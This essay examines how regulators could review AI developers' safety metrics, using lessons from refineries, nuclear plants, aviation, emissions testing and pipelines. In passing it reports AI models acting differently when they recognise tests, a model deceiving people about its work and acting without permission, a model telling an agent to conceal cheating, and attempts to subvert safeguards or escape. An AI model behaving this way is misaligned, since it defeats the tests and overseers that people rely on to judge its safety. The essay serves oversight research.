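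OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some measures OpenAI recommends in the meantime, including tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

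Most of these measures are activities and outputs. A company could carry out all of them without estimating how much they reduce the chance of a disaster. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi expects full implementation would be far better than current practice, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi also worries that OpenAI's habit of listing risks one by one can leave out the risk that matters, as the event tree that omitted theft did.

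By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is examining a related argument about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims can partly be checked against one another. If a model had tried to subvert safeguards during internal use but never in tests, Apollo would have reason to doubt the tests.

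A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. He attributed this partly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers who have released many models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

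### The Texas City explosion

BP had plenty of safety data about its Texas City refinery when part of the refinery exploded on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had judged the refinery's safety largely by its personal injury rate, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the refinery's history. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that the low rate had misled the company. Handrails and gloves reduce everyday injuries but do not stop a tower from overflowing. BP had much the same problem as the company in the worked example, which improved its safeguards against misuse but forgot about theft.

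BP could have tracked releases of flammable material, which would have been a better metric than injuries such as sprained ankles because a release can lead to an explosion. The board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, which BP had not investigated.

A panel chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker noted in 2007 that BP was not the only company to rely on injury rates in this way. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, published a standard four-tier set of indicators for process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The last column of the table lists what a similar scheme might count for AI misuse.

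| Tier | At a refinery | For AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large leak, or one with serious consequences | An attacker uses a model to cause serious harm |
| 2 | A smaller leak | A model gives an attacker dangerous help, but no serious harm follows |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, for example when a relief valve opens | A filter blocks a dangerous answer that the model has already written |
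| 4 | Lapses in upkeep, such as overdue inspections | The company leaves some of its traffic unmonitored |

Events in the lower tiers are more common, so a company can detect a change in their rate sooner. But more has to go wrong before they lead to a disaster, so the link between the two is weaker.

The third tier is easy to neglect because nothing bad has happened. thezvi would most like OpenAI's guidelines to treat a model's attempt to do something it should not do as a misalignment incident, even if a safeguard prevents it. Otherwise a company whose model tries to escape ten times a month and always fails would have the same record as one whose model never tries.

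### Whether precursors predict disasters

The refinery indicators are sensible, but it is harder to show that companies with fewer small leaks have fewer explosions.

Accident investigations provide the most striking evidence for precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

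But investigators find such precursors by looking backwards from a disaster, which makes them seem more predictive than they are. A fair assessment would also count the stuck valves that did not lead to a disaster.

Comparing companies avoids this problem, and the results are less encouraging. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared large US airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher passenger death rate. If anything, theirs was slightly lower. Careful airlines may report more incidents, and common incidents may have different causes from crashes. Fatal crashes are also so rare that the pattern could be due to chance. But a regulator that had ranked these airlines by their non-fatal incidents would have learned little about which had the highest risk of passenger deaths.

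Nuclear regulators try to calculate how serious a precursor is instead of inferring it from past disasters. When something goes wrong at an American plant, the NRC's analysts use an event tree to estimate how likely core damage was, given the failures that had already happened. In the worked example, this method would count each attempt that got past the safeguards as 0.02 of a disaster. A regulator could then compare a year with one bypass and a year with three, even though neither year had a disaster. The 2 percent figure is the method's weak point because nobody can check it against a record of disasters.

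The case for using a precursor is therefore strongest when it is itself a step towards the disaster, such as a leak of flammable vapour or a successful jailbreak by a would-be terrorist, and much weaker when it is a general sign of carefulness, such as a low injury rate. There are no past cases of AI-assisted attacks that killed thousands, so developers would have to defend their precursors by explaining the mechanism that links them to such an attack.

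### Diesel engines that passed the test

At Texas City, the company used a poor metric. A good metric can also stop working once a regulator judges companies by it, because companies may find ways to improve the number without improving the outcome. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from heavy truck engines. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes the laboratory test, which measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but according to Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017), onboard computers adjusted the engines on the road for better fuel economy and responsiveness, which raised emissions above the limit.

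Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the harm included more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to harmful ozone pollution. By one estimate this equalled the emissions of 65 million extra cars a year, and it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million. AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment* points out that they settled without admitting they had broken the law. Critics of the lawsuit argued that the engines had met the only test the agency had written. Whatever the legal merits, a regulator that writes down only the test invites this argument. If it also writes down why a better test result should mean cleaner air, it can more easily object when a company improves its results without making the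 air cleaner.

Volkswagen later used the same method in its diesel cars for nearly seven years. The cars met the limit in the laboratory and emitted more than 40 times as much on the road. After the scandal broke in 2015, the company faced a judgment of $14.7 billion.

Regulators can respond by measuring emissions on the road. According to PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, the 1998 settlement already required the truck engine manufacturers to test vehicles in use. Volkswagen's success in evading the official tests suggests that the EPA applied this lesson too narrowly. *VW defeat devices*, by the ICCT, a research group that studies vehicle emissions, also recommends rigorous testing outside the official approval procedure. Such testing has found diesel cars emitting up to 20 times the limit.

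For AI, a regulator could use undisclosed tests, such as prompts that no developer has seen. It would need to replace them often, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can read the prompts as they arrive. Secrecy alone would not have prevented Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars' software could distinguish a laboratory from a road whatever the details of the test. An undisclosed AI test would also have to look like ordinary use.

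The people who carry out a test can distort it too. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied emissions inspections of cars already on the road. Far fewer cars had readings just above the limit than just below it, as if inspectors were helping borderline cars pass. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars that should have started to fail passed immediately. A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI tests. If the limit on bypass rates is 5 percent, and ten models have rates between 4 and 5 percent but none has a rate between 5 and 6, the developers may be adjusting their tests until their models pass.

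Using several measures makes it harder for a developer to skew the results, especially if different people collect them. A developer might adjust its own jailbreak test, but it would have less control over a public bug bounty or an outsider's sample of real conversations. If the developer's test shows a bypass rate of 5 percent and the bounty suggests 20 percent, the gap is a reason to investigate, and averaging the two into a single score would hide it.

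### Benchmarks that track general capability

A developer can also mislead people without cheating if its safety metric mostly measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general.

The researchers combined 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched, where 100 percent means the same order and zero means no relationship.

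On MT-Bench, which uses an AI model to judge how good a chatbot's answers are, the correlation with capability was 78.7 percent. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1 percent. Correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these two measures of "alignment" behaved much like ordinary capability tests. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

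A metric like this can improve while the danger grows. In the worked example, suppose a more capable model refuses harmful requests more reliably, so the bypass rate falls from 5 to 4 percent. But the model also gives better help to the attackers who get through, and 4 percent of them now succeed instead of 2 percent. The bypass rate has fallen by a fifth, but expected disasters from misuse have risen from 0.02 to 0.032.

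A metric that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, so capability and safety may improve together for that risk. A benchmark could also be unrelated to both capability and safety, so a low correlation does not show that a metric is good. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are easy to criticize as safety metrics because they measure whether people like a model's answers more than whether the model is dangerous.

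The models in the study are now old, and scores on some current safety metrics do not improve with every new model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

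Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability. A regulator could go further and ask how much better a model scored than its capability alone would predict. For example, if a developer's new model scores 74 on a safety benchmark where similarly capable models usually score 70, the developer could reasonably claim credit for those 4 points, but not for the other 10 points gained over its weaker predecessor, which scored 60.

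### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to behave differently in a laboratory, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If training had often rewarded the model for caution in situations that look like tests, it might be less cautious elsewhere.

Models are already fairly good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, although not as well as people could. Recognising a test also affects behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information, when their written reasoning mentioned that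 they might be in a test.

This could produce the kind of error shown in the worked example. If a model lets through 5 percent of serious attempts in tests but 20 percent in real use, the company would underestimate the risk from misuse fourfold, even if it had designed and reported its tests honestly.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends developers track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Developers usually track this by reading the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. OpenAI also recommends hiding the reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, because a model given lower grades for incriminating thoughts could learn to leave them out.

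The best check is to compare test results with what happens in real use. The company in the worked example should expect one successful bypass a year if the bypass rate is 5 percent, as its test found, and four if the rate is 20 percent. Four or more bypasses would occur in only about 2 percent of years at the lower rate, but in more than half of years at the higher rate. A single year of good records would therefore have a reasonable chance of revealing that the test had understated the rate fourfold.

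This depends on the company noticing the bypasses and recording the number of attempts. OpenAI has begun publishing reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. In one, an unreleased model gave an agent unauthorised instructions to conceal instances where it had cheated. But OpenAI warns that the reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The reports can prove that a test missed something, but nobody can use them to correct a bypass rate.

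### Retiring worn-out metrics

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. When staff began to use it that year, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. It has since asked another outside evaluator, Transluce, to look for gaps in its alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

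Tests built from past failures are likely to miss new ones. They also become less informative once developers know the cases, because developers can train models to handle them without fixing the underlying problem. A company should therefore state in advance when it will retire a metric, for example when nearly every model passes, when models usually recognise the test, or when real incidents are much more frequent than the metric implies. Without such a rule, the company could drop any metric whose results had started to look bad.

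Retiring a metric also interrupts the record that a regulator needs to judge progress. The company can avoid this by running the old and new tests on the same model before it drops the old test. Suppose a model has a bypass rate of 5 percent on the old test and 12 percent on a harder new one, and its successor has 9 percent on the new test. Someone who saw only the published figures of 5 and 9 percent would think the safeguards had become weaker. With the 12 percent result, the regulator can see that the rate on the new test fell by a quarter.

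## How a regulator reviews metrics it did not write

A company that has written a good argument for its own metrics is likely to believe it, so under the proposal the regulator checks both the company's numbers and its argument. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power, pipelines and railroads already do something similar, with mixed results.

### The steps of a review

The company in the worked example reports that 5 percent of serious attempts at misuse get past its safeguards. It submits this metric with a definition, the test method, the latest result, the causal argument linking the metric to the outcome goal, and the result that would lead it to act. The submission should also list the metric's known weaknesses, because the company is best placed to know them and, once it has listed them, can't claim later that it didn't know about them.

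The regulator then tries to reproduce the number. Suppose the company ran 400 simulated attacks, of which 20 succeeded. A reviewer who reads them might find that 100 were near-copies of an old jailbreak the filter already blocks. Removing those raises the success rate from 5 percent to 6.7 percent (20 out of 300). The reviewer also has to ask what counts as a success and whether the tested safeguards run on all of the model's traffic. Anthropic's filters, for example, missed 133 million contractor chats.

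An accurate number may still have little to do with the goal, so the reviewer next checks the causal argument for missing steps and routes to disaster. Here the reviewer would ask for a second metric to cover theft of the model's weights. Some links in these arguments are little more than plausible guesses. For example, *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes international guidance that suggests counting trainees per instructor, because a lower number should mean fewer accidents in which poor training played a part. That may be true, but a reviewer should ask for evidence.

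The regulator can now accept the metric, accept it on conditions, or return it with reasons. The reasons should describe the defect and leave the company to find a replacement, or the regulator will end up writing the metrics itself. But a company could then keep submitting bad metrics. Aviation's rules on pilot fatigue suggest a solution. According to the *Safety Management Manual* from ICAO (2018), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, each country sets fixed limits on flying and duty hours. It may also let airlines propose their own systems for managing fatigue, and airlines without the expertise to do so follow the fixed limits. An AI regulator could likewise publish a default metric for each major risk and apply it to any company that has no accepted metric of its own by a set date.

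A regulator that accepts a metric also has to set reporting dates. Operators of US nuclear plants send their indicators to the NRC every quarter. AI developers would also need to report whenever they released a new model or changed a safeguard, because a quarter is a long time in this industry. Some changes in the company itself matter too. Gilbert and colleagues list conditions that may prompt the FAA to re-evaluate an airline, including rapid growth, a merger, high staff turnover and financial distress. Most frontier AI developers would always meet the condition of rapid growth.

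Between reports, the regulator samples the raw records. NRC inspectors compare a plant's reported indicators with its maintenance records and operating logs, and follow up any errors until the plant has corrected them. A modest sample can reveal sloppy record-keeping. If a company has misclassified 5 percent of its incident reports, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Incidents that the company never noticed are much harder to find. If one in 10,000 apparently harmless conversations actually bypassed the filter, the regulator would have to read about 30,000 to have the same chance of finding one. It would do better to sample conversations that the filter came close to blocking.

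Even accurate indicators leave gaps, and the NRC directs its routine inspections at areas the indicators do not fully measure. Gilbert and colleagues stress that monitoring a company's performance supplements ordinary inspections and does not replace them.

### When a figure gets worse

The NRC decides in advance how it will respond to a bad reading. One of its indicators counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. More than 3 brings closer regulatory attention, more than 6 requires a regulatory response, and more than 25 is unacceptable. A plant can cross the lower thresholds while it still has a margin of safety, which leaves time to fix the problem.

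An AI regulator could do the same with successful bypasses. Suppose a company normally has four a quarter. If the regulator set an alert at seven, chance alone would trigger it in 11 percent of quarters, and it would catch a doubling of the true rate in 69 percent of quarters. An alert at nine would cut false alarms to 2 percent of quarters but would catch a doubling in only 41 percent. The regulator could ask for an explanation at seven and require action at nine.

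An alert level can also make a bad record look normal. Guidance from the Tanzanian aviation regulator, TCAA, treats the number of occurrences as acceptable as long as it stays below the alert level. If the regulator bases that level on the company's own history, a company that has always had many incidents can go on having them. The guidance also requires a separate target for improvement, which partly addresses this problem.

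A worse reading may even be a good sign. In 2016 the FAA considered using the number of problems found by manufacturers' own audits as an indicator. A high number over a short period could mean that a new audit system was working well, but if the number stayed high for a long time, it could mean that the company was not fixing the causes. Punishing every increase would discourage companies from looking for problems.

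### Receiving, commenting, accepting and approving

Regulators can give a metric different degrees of endorsement, and the difference matters most when the metric turns out to be wrong.

| Regulator's action | What it means | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | The regulator keeps the submission on file and may check that it is complete | The company, since the regulator has expressed no view |
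| Commenting | The regulator states its objections, but the company may go ahead anyway | The company, which can no longer say that nobody warned it |
| Accepting | The regulator lets the company use the metric for now and can change its mind | The company for the metric and the data, and the regulator for any carelessness in its review |
| Approving | The regulator finds the metric adequate, and the company may not rely on it without that finding | The company for honest data, and the regulator for its judgment that the metric was good enough |

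Laws use these words inconsistently, so a statute would have to define them. In the United States, people can rarely sue a federal agency over a judgment of this kind, and the agency would answer for its errors mostly to Congress and the public.

The Department of Agriculture comes close to just receiving meat plants' hygiene plans, because it does not approve them beforehand. Approval gives the regulator more power, but it also gives the company a defence. Defenders of the truck engine manufacturers pointed to the official test, and an AI company could similarly point to its approved metric after a disaster.

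For most safety metrics, acceptance for a fixed period seems better than approval. The company stays responsible for the metric, and the regulator can ask for a better one without having to prove that it made a mistake. Approval makes more sense where permission to release a dangerous model depends on a single number.

### Safety indicators in aviation

International aviation rules come closer than most to the proposal. Under ICAO's 2018 manual, a country states its safety objectives, chooses indicators and targets to track them, and uses these to set an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation industry. Airlines and other companies propose their own indicators, and the manual tells countries to train inspectors to judge whether to accept them.

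ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) replaces the acceptable level with more basic requirements for managing safety performance, which apply from 26 November 2026. The agency cites the trouble many countries had in establishing the level and the difficulty of finding meaningful indicators with data to support them. It expects the aviation community to need two to five years to develop the necessary skills.

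This is a warning for the proposal, since aviation has far more data than frontier AI and decades of experience using it. But ICAO's rules apply to countries with very small aviation authorities as well as to the United States, and ICAO has kept the requirement to measure safety performance. Its experience suggests that a regulator should expect to spend years learning to set a goal and choose indicators for it.

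The United States gives airlines a lot of freedom in how they manage safety. A rule published in 2015 required them to have a safety management system by 2018, which is an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking whether the controls work. Each airline sets measurable safety objectives and decides how much risk is acceptable, and Gilbert and colleagues note that the rule gives no guidance on how to do so. The FAA had to approve each airline's plan for introducing the system. It can reject a system that lacks a required process, but the rule gives it little basis for rejecting an airline's view of acceptable risk.

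Inspectors use questionnaires to record whether an airline has a process for determining acceptable risk, answering yes, no or not applicable. The questions reproduced in the survey do not cover how good the process is. FAA staff told the survey team that they were adapting the questionnaires to check whether airlines were using their systems correctly, and that inspectors are asked to judge effectiveness.

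It is still unclear how much the rule has improved safety. In an August 2025 interim version of the survey, seven years after the airlines' deadline, Gilbert and colleagues proposed comparing airlines' safety before and after they introduced the systems. They also proposed studying whether the FAA could standardise a minimum set of indicators. A common set would make airlines easier to compare, and a similar set would do the same for AI developers.

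The FAA went further in its 2016 trial with seven aircraft manufacturers. Possible indicators included faulty parts that got past quality checks, parts rejected on arrival from suppliers, and reports of problems in service. The FAA and each manufacturer would agree on thresholds, and crossing one would prompt corrective action. The FAA hoped to visit factories less often if the indicators showed that a manufacturer's controls were working. Staff emphasised that a company which stayed within the thresholds would still have to comply with every regulation. Gilbert and colleagues could not establish whether the FAA changed its practices after the trial.

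### Boeing after the door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal.

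The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX beyond 38 aircraft a month and gave the company 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems. Boeing's plan, published in May 2024, included six indicators of the health of its factories:

- the share of employees who were proficient at their jobs
- hours spent correcting defects in parts from suppliers and Boeing's own workshops
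- shortages of parts
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs that moved down the line with the aircraft
- quality defects found in each aircraft before delivery

FAA officials met Boeing regularly to review the figures, and the agency kept more inspectors in the factories. In October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to produce 42 aircraft a month after its inspectors reviewed the production lines.

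Boeing's indicators had a fairly clear causal link to the accident, because rework and unfinished jobs create occasions for somebody to remove a part and forget to put it back properly. The FAA could also refuse something Boeing badly wanted, which gave the company a strong reason to improve the figures. The equivalent for an AI developer might be permission to release a more capable model.

But the indicators would not have caught the immediate mistake. A count based on factory records cannot include a removal that nobody recorded, so inspectors have to look at the aircraft to find one. The return to growth also does not show that the risk of another such failure has fallen by any particular amount, because the indicators measure production quality and failures in flight are rare. The FAA made a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, and an AI regulator would probably have to do something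 similar.

### Pipeline cybersecurity and medical software

In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, responded with detailed instructions. Operators complained that these were too rigid for their varied equipment, and in July 2022 the TSA replaced them with a directive that stated required outcomes.

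For example, a pipeline operator must divide its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if criminals break into the office computers. It must also control access to critical systems, monitor them for attacks, and fix known weaknesses promptly. The operator chooses the measures and describes them in a plan. The TSA can refuse to approve the plan. After approving a plan, the TSA inspects the operator to check that it is following it.

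The TSA tightened the directive in 2023, requiring operators to submit yearly plans for testing whether their measures work and to report the results. In November 2024 it proposed making similar requirements permanent. The approach has lasted, and it shows that a regulator can approve many different plans under one set of requirements. But most of the TSA's "outcomes" describe good defences. In the terms used earlier, they are closer to outputs than to outcomes, since an operator could achieve all four and still suffer a damaging attack. The directive sets no limit on how often shutdowns may occur, so nobody can use it to judge whether the required defences are enough.

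The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to judge companies instead of products. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, for a pilot programme on medical software. The FDA planned to assess each company against five principles, including patient safety, product quality and responsibility for cybersecurity. Each company would make its case largely with measures it already used. A company that did well would become "precertified" and could bring lower-risk software to market with a faster review or none at all.

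The FDA never precertified a company under the pilot. It had to use its existing procedures for any product, so it could not offer companies the reward the programme depended on. When it ended the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that the approach would need a new law.

The pilot ended too soon to show whether companies with good indicators make safer software, but it did show that legal powers matter. The TSA could make an operator rewrite its plan and the FAA could limit Boeing's production, but the FDA was testing incentives it had no authority to put in place. An AI regulator could only comment on a company's metrics unless it had the power to send them back, or to withhold something if the company refused to fix them.

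### Staff and expertise

Reviewing somebody else's metrics takes more skill than checking compliance with a list. ICAO warns that performance-based rules require more expertise and resources, partly because every company complies in its own way. They are also harder to enforce. An airline may be able to show that it has a system for reporting hazards but not that the system finds any, so an inspector has to look at the number, type and seriousness of the hazards reported. ICAO recommends training inspectors in data analysis, negotiation and conflict resolution.

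FAA staff told Gilbert and colleagues that changing inspectors' habits was one of their biggest challenges, since going through a fixed list is easier than deciding what a set of data means. The agency has been making the change gradually for about ten years. The survey also found that some companies understand safety management systems poorly, and that educating them takes a good deal of the FAA's time. Frontier AI developers probably need less help of this kind, but a regulator might have more trouble keeping up with them.

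The US railroad regulator has made little progress towards such expertise. Large freight railroads must have a risk reduction programme in which they identify hazards and set their own performance standards. In 2024, a National Academies committee studying very long trains found that an audit of one programme had checked whether the railroad was following its written plan, but had not critically evaluated the quality of its risk analysis. The committee advised the regulator to ask Congress for money to hire and train auditors "skilled in reviewing safety management systems".

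The Federal Railroad Administration replied on 13 December 2024 that it was too early to draw conclusions about the programmes or its oversight of them. It had approved the large railroads' plans in the first half of 2022, after asking for resubmissions, and each railroad had three years to carry out its plan. It had conducted two audits of the parts already in place and intended to audit the programmes' effectiveness once they were complete. It promised to keep the committee's recommendations in mind but did not commit to asking for the money.

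The regulator had a weak reason for postponing the hiring. It was right that a programme cannot show its full benefits before it is fully in place, but the railroads' deadlines fell between March and July 2025, and the regulator would need skilled auditors from then on. The timetable is also a warning for AI. Congress passed the underlying law in 2008, the regulator published its rule in 2020, and the railroads were already running the longer trains by the time the regulator approved the plans.

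AI regulators and testing institutes have some of the necessary expertise but not always the powers. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the safety of the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, require changes and impose fines. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release, but it depends on the developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also works with developers mainly through voluntary agreements.

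A regulator may need fairly few people to review these metrics. Suppose 12 developers each submit ten metrics, and one specialist needs six weeks to review each metric for the first time. That is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 specialists for a year. If each developer's quarterly report takes another four weeks to check, the regulator needs about four more. These figures are guesses, and new models could double the work by making companies replace their metrics. But even 40 people would be a small team for a national regulator. The hard part would be hiring them, since they could earn much more at the companies they were reviewing.

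### Private verifiers

A regulator that cannot hire enough experts could let private bodies do some of the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee several competing bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball wrote the paper as a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation on the idea.

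Private verifiers are worth considering because they can pay higher salaries than government agencies and change their methods without a long public consultation. Competition between them might also reveal which methods work best. Ball adds that companies that share safety information directly risk breaking competition law, so they need a third party to pass it on. A verifier that had seen how five companies measured jailbreaks could tell a sixth that its test was unusually easy.

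The main objection is that companies would choose and pay their own examiners. A strict verifier might lose customers to a more lenient one. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

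The experiment suggests that private verification can work if the company has no control over who checks it. A government could apply the same rules to AI by charging developers a levy, assigning verifiers itself and repeating a sample of their tests. It could also bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess, and deny companies the right to approve what verifiers publish, which OpenAI had with METR's evaluation. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer that dislikes its terms can choose not to take part.

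Auditors who are independent of the company do not always review it thoroughly either. US offshore oil operators must have their safety management systems audited regularly. In a 2024 report described by Gilbert and colleagues, the offshore regulator found that accredited auditors often used checklists to compare these systems with a 19-year-old standard and a 13-year-old regulation. Many of the operators' proposed corrections were "remedial or superficial in nature", and problems from earlier audits had come back.

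Government would still need its own experts if it used private verifiers. ICAO lets countries delegate tasks to private bodies, but the country remains responsible. It needs enough staff to deal with the private body and use what it provides, and it should keep access to the records. Government staff must be able to recognise a bad verifier, which takes much the same knowledge as recognising a bad metric. Verifiers would also recruit from the same small group of specialists as the regulator and the companies.

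Ball points out that the government can observe frontier AI development fairly easily, without a huge increase in staff, because so few companies are involved. He uses this to explain why governance should start with the frontier, but it also weakens the case for delegating the whole review. Dozens of reviewers might be enough, because the regulator would not have to oversee thousands of companies, as aviation and food safety regulators do.

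A regulator could reasonably hire private bodies to run tests, search for jailbreaks and sample records, but keep the decision to accept or return a metric for itself. Under Ball's scheme, a verifier's certificate would have much the same effect as approval, and would also limit the right of people harmed by misuse to sue the developer. If the verifier had accepted a bad metric, those people could be left to bear the harm caused by its mistake.

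## What auditors found when they examined safety regulators

Regulators can also fail to measure whether their own work makes anyone safer. Government auditors in the United States and Canada have examined pipeline and railroad regulators several times. They found that the agencies often knew how many inspections they had done, or whether companies were obeying a rule, but not what the inspections or the rule had achieved.

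### What a performance audit asks

A performance audit examines how well a public programme works, whereas a financial audit checks whether an organisation's accounts are accurate. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out performance audits for Congress. Its auditors read an agency's plans, analyse its data, and interview its officials and the companies it regulates. GAO cannot force an agency to follow a recommendation, but it later checks what the agency did and publishes what it finds.

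GAO bases its standard largely on a 1993 law, strengthened in 2010, that governs how federal agencies plan and report their results. Under it, an agency should set a goal, measure its progress against a target with a timeframe, and use the results. For example, a pipeline regulator that wants fewer spills might count spills of more than five barrels and aim to cut them by 20 percent by 2030. If they had fallen by only 5 percent by then, the regulator would have to find out why and consider changing its rules. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2023) condenses the office's past advice into 13 practices that cover the same steps.

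A promise can include a deadline and still fail this standard. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) describes how the White House budget office promised that certain public services would all have staff with the required customer-service skills by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office did not specify the skills or how it would measure them, so nobody could tell whether it had kept its promise.

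The standard closely matches the proposal's outcome goal and evaluation timeframe. It is less relevant to the proposal's other two parts, because GAO mainly examines whether a regulator measures its own results, and only sometimes whether it checks the figures companies produce.

A legal duty to review results does not guarantee a useful review. A 2024 law requires US agencies to review every year whether their programmes are contributing to their goals. *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance*, Gerton's interview with GAO's Lori Atkinson, reports that the budget office's guidance left out parts of the law, including how agencies should assess risk and evidence. None of the four agencies GAO examined had fully followed the law, and the State Department held no review in 2025. An AI regulator with a fixed review date would probably also need somebody outside it to check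 that the review took place.

### A pipeline rule without a test of success

In 2010, a pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, spilled more than 840,000 gallons of crude oil. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates US pipelines, began work on a stricter rule that year and finished it in 2019. Operators already had to inspect pipelines in places where a spill would do the most harm, and the new rule extended these inspections to most other places. It also required operators to begin checking their pipelines within 72 hours of a natural disaster, and gave them until 2040 to make their pipes accessible to devices that inspect from the inside.

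At Congress's request, GAO audited the rule in *Pipeline Safety* (2021). Auditors analysed ten years of accident data and interviewed 11 pipeline operators, PHMSA officials and regulators from six states. Most interviewees expected the rule to improve safety. PHMSA wanted it to, but had no measures, targets or timeframes for checking whether it did. Its officials said the data did not exist yet because some of the rule's deadlines were many years away.

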